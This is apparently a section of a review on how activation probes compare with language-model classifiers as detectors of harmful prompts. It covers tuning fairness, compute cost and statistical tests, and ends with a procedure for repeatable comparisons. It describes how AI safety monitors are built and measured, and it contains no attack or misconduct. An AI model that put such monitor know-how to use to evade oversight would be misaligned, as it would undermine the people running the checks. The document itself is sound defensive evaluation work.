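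The team did not use the other two sources to make these choices. On a collection of prompts written to provoke harmful behaviour, the probes beat every language model except prompted Llama-3.3-70B. On social-media posts about mental health, they did worse than nearly all of the language models. The team suggests that judgements of stakes are especially fuzzy for the prompts, and doesn't know why the probes did poorly on the posts.

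Fine-tuning was sensitive to settings unrelated to the choice between probes and language models. For Gemma-3-12B, reducing the number of batches processed before each weight update from 128 to 4 raised AUROC on development data about tool use from below 0.7 to about 0.9. Even with the better setting, Gemma-3-12B did worse than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on the two sources without development data, and the team suspects that it needed more tuning. The probes' lead over Gemma-3-12B is therefore weak evidence that probes are better than 12-billion-parameter classifiers. The team also warns that a more extensive search might change the ranking of the methods.

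Asking the prompted models to reason before answering raised Gemma-3-12B's mean AUROC from 0.908 to 0.959 and lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.970 to 0.928, so Gemma-3-12B went from scoring lower than Llama-3.3-70B to scoring higher.

The mean probe was among the three best. The probe that takes the highest moving average, which worked at Anthropic, did worse. The results probably differ because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it, while a request about a weapon may take up only a small part of a long prompt.

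### Extra labels for the probe

The strongest result in favour of probes comes from an experiment in which only the probes received extra training data. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised the probes' mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 examples, the probes' mean AUROC exceeded 0.97, higher than that of any of the language models.

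The team didn't give these examples to the fine-tuned language models, which it lists as a limitation. The experiment therefore shows that a company with 256 labelled conversations can train a probe that beats a prompted 70-billion-parameter model, but not whether a probe or a small language model would perform better if trained on those labels.

Tillman and Mossing found that probes could beat prompted GPT-4o without this kind of help. McKenzie and colleagues offer two explanations for the different results. Their own probes had to generalise from synthetic texts to real ones, a larger change than in the earlier study. They had also put more work into their prompts, which would have made the prompted models harder for probes to beat.

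The paper's estimate that probes need about a million times less computation than a language-model classifier is easy to check. The attention probe needs 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 operations per token, and Llama-3.1-8B needs about 16 billion. However, the estimate assumes that the company already runs Llama-3.3-70B to answer its users. A company that ran it only to obtain activations would need about 140 billion operations per token, nearly nine times as many as the 8B classifier needs.

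### Polynomial probes

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tried to improve on the linear probe by adding products of activations. If z is the list of activations averaged over a prompt, their probe computes

score = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ,

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64, and training sets b, w, λ and u. Suppose there are two activations, each either 1 or −1, and a prompt is harmful when they are equal. No linear probe can separate the classes, but (z₁ + z₂)² is 4 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one.

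Oldfield and colleagues train the terms one power at a time and keep the earlier ones fixed. A monitor can then compute the higher powers only for prompts that the linear part doesn't clearly classify.

The comparison with other probes is well controlled. All the probes were trained on WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training prompts. The polynomial probe and the small neural networks had almost the same number of weights and were tried with the same 27 combinations of hyperparameters, and the results are averages over five seeds. The polynomial probe had the highest F1 on three of the four language models, but it led the runner-up by only 0.04 to 0.19 points. On the fourth, it was 0.30 points behind another probe. The test set has 1,700 prompts, so a difference of 0.07 points corresponds to roughly one prompt.

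The polynomial probe's lead over the linear probe is larger on three of the models, at 0.8 to 1.4 points, but it can depend on the layer. The main results for Llama-3.2-3B come from layer 16, the better of two candidates, where the polynomial probe leads by about 1.3 points. In a wider search over six layers, both probes had their best validation score at layer 12. The polynomial probe's test F1 at that layer is 84.78 and the linear probe's is 84.62, so selecting the layer by validation score removes most of the lead on this model.

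### Undertuned probes and unfamiliar policies

A comparison can also be unfair to the probe. In *Fabien's Shortform*, Roger, who co-wrote the Anthropic study, discussed whether a linear probe could match a defence that retrains small sets of added weights inside a language model. He expected more flexible probes, such as attention probes, to do as well as this defence, but thought they might need as much tuning as the defence had received, so he didn't consider them a baseline that other researchers ought to try.

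That is a reasonable limit on how much work to expect from someone proposing a new method, but it means that beating a barely tuned probe is weak evidence. Roger was similarly cautious about his own results. He quickly tried a classifier with retrained weights and found it worse than a linear probe, but said his hyperparameter search might not have been good enough.

A comparison in an appendix by Oldfield and colleagues has the opposite bias. They compared their probes on Gemma-3-27B with five language-model classifiers. The polynomial probe had an F1 of 88.5 and the linear probe 86.9, ahead of GPT-4o mini at 86.6, Claude 3 Haiku at 83.2, o3-mini at 82.0, Llama Guard 3 at 76.9 and ShieldGemma at 69.9.

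Oldfield and colleagues trained the probes on about 69,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, which also supplied the test data, but didn't train any of the language models on it. The two guard models had been trained on other policies, and the three general models received a single prompt that the team had made little effort to optimise. The prompt's examples of harm are self-harm, serious crime, weapons and cybercrime, while WildGuardMix also covers social stereotypes and private information. Some of the language models' errors may therefore reflect different definitions of harm. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge the lack of training and prompt tuning, and call the experiments preliminary.

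The probes had similar trouble when the policy changed. The polynomial probe's F1 was 57.7 on ToxicChat and 69.0 on OpenAI Moderation, and the linear probe's was 46.3 and 66.3. Oldfield and colleagues attribute the many false alarms mainly to different definitions of harm. For instance, the probe flagged a request for a love story in which the girl dies, which ToxicChat labels harmless.

WildGuard, trained on WildGuardMix, would have been a fairer baseline. The F1 scores that Lek and colleagues measured for it on these two datasets are higher than the polynomial probe's, but the two teams may have prepared the datasets differently.

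The same bias may affect other comparisons. Jiao and colleagues emphasise that their layer-combining probe has 250 times fewer trainable weights than the guard models it beats, but the probe was also trained on examples from the benchmarks used to test it. However, Llama Guard 3 had no extra training in Mishra and colleagues' study and still outperformed the linear probe at the instruction token.

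### What each study held equal

The table covers the comparisons between probes and language models, so it leaves out Oldfield and colleagues' better-controlled comparison among probes.

| Study | Same training data | Search given to each side | Data used for selection | Held-out sources | Error bars | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Yes | Probes: penalty strength, smoothing. Retrained layers: learning rate. Smaller models: not reported | Penalty: similar data from an earlier experiment. Learning rate: test performance in early trials. Smoothing: not reported | Partly: attacks by human testers, and disguises both seen and unseen in training | None, but averages over two or three data orderings | Assumed: 0.1% of the main model for the moving-average probe, 4.25% for one retrained layer |
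| McKenzie and colleagues | Yes for fine-tuned models; prompted models had none | Probes: hyperparameters, layer, six pooling rules. Fine-tuned models: limited search. Prompted models: four prompts | Layer: training data. Pooling and prompts: development data from four test sources | Six, of which two also played no part in selection | From three runs for trained classifiers; none for prompted ones | 16,384 operations per token for the attention probe, about 16 billion for an 8B model |
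| Oldfield and colleagues | No | Probes: 6 to 27 settings. General models: one prompt. Guard models: threshold for ShieldGemma only | Probes: a held-back part of the training set. ShieldGemma's threshold: not reported | None | Not reported | Number of weights only: 5,377 for the linear probe, 8 billion for Llama Guard 3 |

Probes take little extra compute to run only if the company already runs the model that supplies the activations, which all three studies assume. This doesn't depend on how well the probes or the classifiers were tuned.

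The case for using a probe as a first filter is also fairly robust. If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model and passes 5% of harmless prompts to a full-size classifier, the total compute for harmless traffic is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1% of the main model's. Cunningham and colleagues found that such a system could cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. In McKenzie and colleagues' design, the language model scores only the conversations where the probe is least certain, and the system averages the two scores. With fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scoring 40% of conversations, the system performed as well as that model did when it scored all of them.

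These gains are possible because the two kinds of detector make different mistakes, as *Activation Monitoring* had already reported. The probe doesn't have to be the better detector for the combination to help, so unequal tuning is less of a problem here. But adding a poor detector can still make results worse, and combining the probe with prompted Gemma-3-1B gave much worse results than the probe alone.

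The size of the language model that a probe can match is much less certain. At Anthropic, the best probes performed between models with 2% and 9% of the main model's running cost. In McKenzie and colleagues' study, the comparable language models had 11% to 17% as many parameters as the model that supplied the activations. The two studies used different tasks and metrics, and each figure would change with another pooling rule or better-tuned competing classifiers, so neither applies to probes and language models in general.

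The evidence that probes outperform strong language models depends more on treating the two methods unequally than the other evidence does. In both Oldfield and colleagues' appendix and the experiment with 256 extra labels, only the probes had training examples from the target data. Without such examples, more tuning may not be enough for probes to outperform language models. In the Gemini study, prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed slightly ahead of probes that had a far larger tuning budget.

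## Statistical tests and a procedure for a repeatable comparison

Many of the leads in these comparisons are small, some only one or two test prompts. A detector can gain a lead that small through luck in the choice of test texts, and a statistical test estimates how easily that could happen. Training and tuning also involve luck, which the most common tests don't account for.

### McNemar's test

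Suppose detectors A and B judge the same 1,000 texts. Both are right on 880 and both are wrong on 55. Only A is right on 40, and only B is right on 25, so A's accuracy is 92.0% and B's is 90.5%.

McNemar's test uses only the 65 texts on which one detector is right and the other wrong. If the detectors were equally accurate, each of these texts would be as likely to favour A as B. The test statistic is

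(40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 225 / 65 = 3.46.

If the detectors are equally accurate, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so A's lead of 1.5 points is not significant at the 5% level. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it because counts are whole numbers, which gives 3.02 here.

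Correcting one wrong label could change the result. If the label of one text that only B had got right were corrected, the split would become 41 to 24, and both versions of the statistic would exceed 3.84. The same 1.5-point lead would be much weaker evidence if the detectors disagreed more often. With a split of 100 to 85, the statistic would be only 1.22.

A simpler test compares the two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends McNemar's test instead, following Dietterich. In the example, the simpler test would give A's lead a standard error of 1.26 points rather than 0.80, because it ignores that both detectors were tested on the same easy and hard texts.

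McNemar's test can also compare hit rates. The researcher sets both thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate and then applies the test only to the harmful texts.

### The paired bootstrap

AUROC depends on how a detector ranks pairs of texts, so there are no right and wrong answers to count for each text. Researchers can use a paired bootstrap instead:

1. Draw a new test set from the old one with replacement, taking as many harmful and harmless texts as before.
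2. Calculate both detectors' AUROCs on this set and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval.

In the invented example with ten test texts, detector A had an AUROC of 0.875 and detector B had 0.75. B was behind only because it gave harmful text 4 the lowest score. Four random draws with replacement from the four harmful texts miss text 4 with a probability of (3/4)⁴, or 32%. When text 4 is missing, B ranks every pair correctly and A can at best tie. A's AUROC minus B's is therefore zero or negative in at least 32% of resamples, so the 95% interval includes zero and the test set is too small to support A's lead.

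The same method works for F1 and other metrics. *Comparison of classifiers in challenge scheme* (2023) applies it to contest entries. An entry with an F1 of 0.715 scored significantly higher than one with 0.685, but not significantly higher than one with 0.703.

Both tests assume that the texts are independent. If a test set contains ten rewordings of each request, the researcher should draw whole requests and keep their rewordings together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrased questions. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

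### What these tests leave out

Dietterich distinguishes between choosing a trained classifier, such as one to build into a blood-cell instrument, and choosing a learning algorithm, such as one for an email program that learns to recognize each user's junk mail. McNemar's test helps with the first choice. Both it and the paired bootstrap treat the two trained classifiers as fixed, so neither can measure how much the result would change with other training data or another seed.

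Larger test sets don't remove the uncertainty caused by the choice of prompt and judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows in simulations that ordinary confidence intervals become less reliable as the number of test items grows, because the intervals shrink while the variation from prompt and judge stays the same.

Repeating only the evaluation doesn't measure variation between training runs, because the model's weights don't change. *StepGuard* (2026) reports standard deviations below one point for guard models evaluated three times, and notes this limitation. For another guard model, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports standard deviations over three training seeds. They range from 0.10 to 1.08 points of F1 for classifying prompts, and reach 2.32 points on a second task.

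Probe performance can vary far more between runs on unfamiliar data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a language model's answers are correct. Across three seeds, which also changed the data splits, the standard deviation of the AUROC was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models. When the probes were tested on another dataset, the standard deviation was about 0.20 for two of the models. The spread measured on familiar data can therefore understate the spread on a held-out source by a factor of ten.

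### How much each source of variation contributes

Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) measured these sources of variation on five tasks, including image classification and two language tasks. They changed each source 200 times while keeping the others fixed. The choice of data caused the most variance. The random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the hyperparameter search had about the same effect as changing the starting weights. The total variation was about as large as a typical published improvement on these tasks.

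None of the five tasks involved detecting harmful text, so the proportions may differ for detectors. The seed matters even less for some linear probes. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so changing the seed has no effect if training converges. An error bar based only on seeds would then be zero, even if the probe depended heavily on its training examples.

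Ideally, a researcher would repeat everything, including the hyperparameter search. With k repeats and T configurations per search, that takes about k × T training runs, compared with k + T if the researcher tunes once and reuses the settings. For 100 repeats, Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours when they repeated the search each time and 21 hours when they tuned once.

The cheaper version has a drawback. All its runs share one set of tuned settings, so their scores err in the same direction. If each score has variance σ² and the average correlation between scores is ρ, the variance of their mean is

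σ²/k + ρσ²(k − 1)/k.

The second term doesn't disappear as k grows. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points and a correlation of 0.2, the mean of 100 such runs has a standard error of 0.55 points, about the same as the mean of five complete repeats.

Runs are less correlated when more than the seed changes between them. Bouthillier and colleagues found that 100 runs that varied only the starting weights were equivalent to at most about two complete repeats. Varying everything except the hyperparameters raised this to between 2 and 100, depending on the task.

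They also simulated how often researchers would reach the wrong conclusion. Comparing single runs produced a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the differences large enough to matter. Their proposed test instead estimates P(A > B), the probability that A scores higher than B in one pair of runs. It produced a false winner about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of the differences large enough to matter.

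Under this test, a researcher accepts A as better if the confidence interval for P(A > B) lies entirely above 0.5 and its upper end exceeds 0.75. The second condition is fairly weak, since it requires only that the data don't rule out a probability above 0.75. To keep both kinds of error at 5% when the true probability is 0.75, a researcher needs

N ≥ (3.29 / (√6 × (0.75 − 0.5)))² = 28.9,

or 29 pairs of runs. If the true probability is 0.6, the same formula gives 181.

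Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible, using many random splits instead of one fixed test set, and accounting for the measured variance before concluding that one method is better. The second recommendation needs a change for detectors, because a detector can score well on random splits by recognising a text's source. A researcher can vary the training and validation data at random and still test on sources absent from both.

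Their method also doesn't apply to models that researchers can't retrain, such as commercial models used as prompted classifiers. For those, researchers can still repeat the choice of prompt and draw new test data.

### An example with five complete repeats

Suppose two methods each go through five complete repeats, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The standard error of the difference between their means is

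√(1.2²/5 + 1.2²/5) = 0.76 points.

With so few repeats, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.31 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 1.96. One method must lead by about 1.75 points before the interval excludes zero, so a lead of 1.5 points isn't enough.

Pairing can reduce the standard error. If both methods use the same data split in each repeat, an easy split raises both scores and has less effect on the difference. With a correlation of 0.5 between the paired scores, the standard error falls from 0.76 to 0.54 points.

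For two reasons, though, the 0.76 is best treated as a minimum unless each repeat has fresh data. If all the repeats use the same test texts, the 0.76 doesn't include the variation from drawing those texts, which the researcher has to add. The formula also assumes independent repeats, but repeats drawn from one dataset share many examples. Dietterich found that t-tests on repeated random splits often detect differences that don't exist, and advises against using them at all.

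### Correcting for many comparisons

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in one of 20 comparisons between equally good detectors. Nine detectors form 36 pairs. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict but still keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or below. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

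In an example, *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) compares the default settings of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, with three tuned versions. The p-values are 0.016 for tuning two settings together, 0.019 for tuning only the first and 0.607 for tuning only the second. Bonferroni's limit is 0.0167 for all three, so only the first result is significant. Holm's limits are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two results are significant.

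A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison a researcher made, including unreported ones. *evalci* (2026) applies Holm's method to all 36 pairs of nine language models. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking are not significant, including one of 1.3 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) offers a single statistical model for such rankings, which also handles paired scores and clusters of related questions.

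Correcting the final tests for multiple comparisons doesn't remove selection bias. A team that tries 100 probes on the test data and then runs one McNemar's test on the best one has made far more than one comparison.

### Averages that hide reversals

Suppose detector A leads detector B by 9 points on one dataset and trails it by 1 point on each of four others. A's average lead is 1 point, so someone who chose by the average would pick A, even if their traffic resembled one of the four datasets on which B is better.

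Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which limits the influence of a single large difference. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of each method's wins. In the example, A's one win has rank 5 and B's four wins share ranks 1 to 4, so the totals are 5 for A and 10 for B.

This test needs more datasets than most detector papers have. With five datasets, the two-sided p-value is 0.0625 even if one method is better on all of them. A method can also be significantly better overall but worse on some datasets, as in Demšar's comparison of C4.5 with and without tuning, where tuning lowers the AUROC on two of the 14 datasets. Researchers should therefore report the difference on each dataset alongside any average.

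### A procedure for comparing detectors

The times below are for a hypothetical team that needs one minute to train a probe on saved activations and five hours to fine-tune a guard model.

1. State the claim. Before running anything, the team writes down the definition of harm, the test sources, the metric and the smallest lead that would matter. It also states whether the claim concerns two trained detectors or two methods. This prevents it from choosing a favourable metric afterwards. The cost is a day or so of work and the loss of some freedom to change course.

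2. Give each method the same search effort. Otherwise, the method with more trials can win just by having more chances. The team sets a budget of, say, 50 configurations per method, counting prompts as configurations for a prompted classifier. If one method gets labelled examples from the target data, the others should too. The main cost is tuning the competitors, which takes 250 hours for the guard model. Equal trials can therefore mean very unequal compute, and the team should report both.

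3. Tune features and hyperparameters together. Tuning them separately can miss the best combination. With 32 layers, three pooling rules and five penalty strengths, a probe has 480 configurations. Trying them all takes eight hours, but 50 random ones have about a 92% chance of including one of the best 5%.

4. Select on separate data. The team uses validation data to choose the configuration, seed, prompt and threshold, which keeps selection bias out of the test score. This costs labelled texts. A team with few of them can use nested validation, which costs more training runs instead.

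5. Include a text-only baseline, tuned and tested like the other detectors. Without one, a probe can get credit for information that is plain from the words. This costs a few minutes on an ordinary computer.

6. Test on new sources. A random split can reward a detector for recognising where a text came from. Leaving out each of seven datasets in turn multiplies the training runs by seven. Scores also vary more on new sources. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), the standard deviation of one probe's score over five seeds was 0.10 on a single dataset with a different task, and 0.05 when averaged over three datasets.

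7. Fix the false-alarm rate. This prevents a detector from winning by flagging more of everything. The team sets each threshold on harmless calibration texts and reports the false-alarm rate on the test data as well, because the two often differ. The cost is extra harmless data, at least 299 independent texts for a 1% target.

8. Repeat the whole pipeline, with new training samples, seeds and hyperparameter searches. This prevents the team from mistaking one lucky run for a better method. Five repeats of a 50-configuration search take 250 runs, which is about four hours for the probe and 1,250 for the guard model, before any multiplication for held-out datasets.

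9. Publish every configuration tried, with its settings and its score on each text. Readers can then see how much searching preceded the winning result and run the paired tests themselves. *SafetyRepro* (2026) illustrates the need for this. On XSTest, changing only the evaluation settings could put three language models in any of their six possible orders. The files are small, at 250,000 scores for 250 configurations and 1,000 texts. The greater cost may be confidentiality, since some attack prompts are too dangerous to release. The team can replace those with identification numbers and still publish the scores.

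### A version for small budgets

A team that compares only probes and word counts usually has the resources to complete all nine steps. Fine-tuning a guard model makes the procedure resource-intensive, but a smaller team can avoid most of that burden by cutting back in three places.

| Part of the procedure | Full version | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 50 configurations per method | 10 configurations per method |
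| New sources | Each dataset held out in turn | Two datasets held out together, once |
| Repeats | Five complete repeats | One search, then five runs with new seeds and training samples |

On one set of sources, the smaller search and less compute-intensive repeats cut the guard model's training time from 1,250 hours to 75. The reduced version keeps the separate validation data, the text-only baseline and the published configurations, all of which require few resources. Its error bars leave out the variation from tuning, so the team should report this omission and be more cautious about small differences between the methods.

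If even five runs of the guard model are too many, the team can estimate the variance between seeds from other models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) pools this variance from models trained several times and applies it to similar models trained only once. This is reasonable for two versions of the same guard model, but a probe's variance is a poor estimate of a guard model's.

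Dietterich recommends McNemar's test when a team can train each method only once. When a team can train each method ten times, he recommends splitting the data in half five times, each time training on each half and testing on the other, because this also measures how the choice of training data affects the results. A team that trains each method once can claim that its probe beat a particular guard model on particular texts, but not that another team's probe would do the same.
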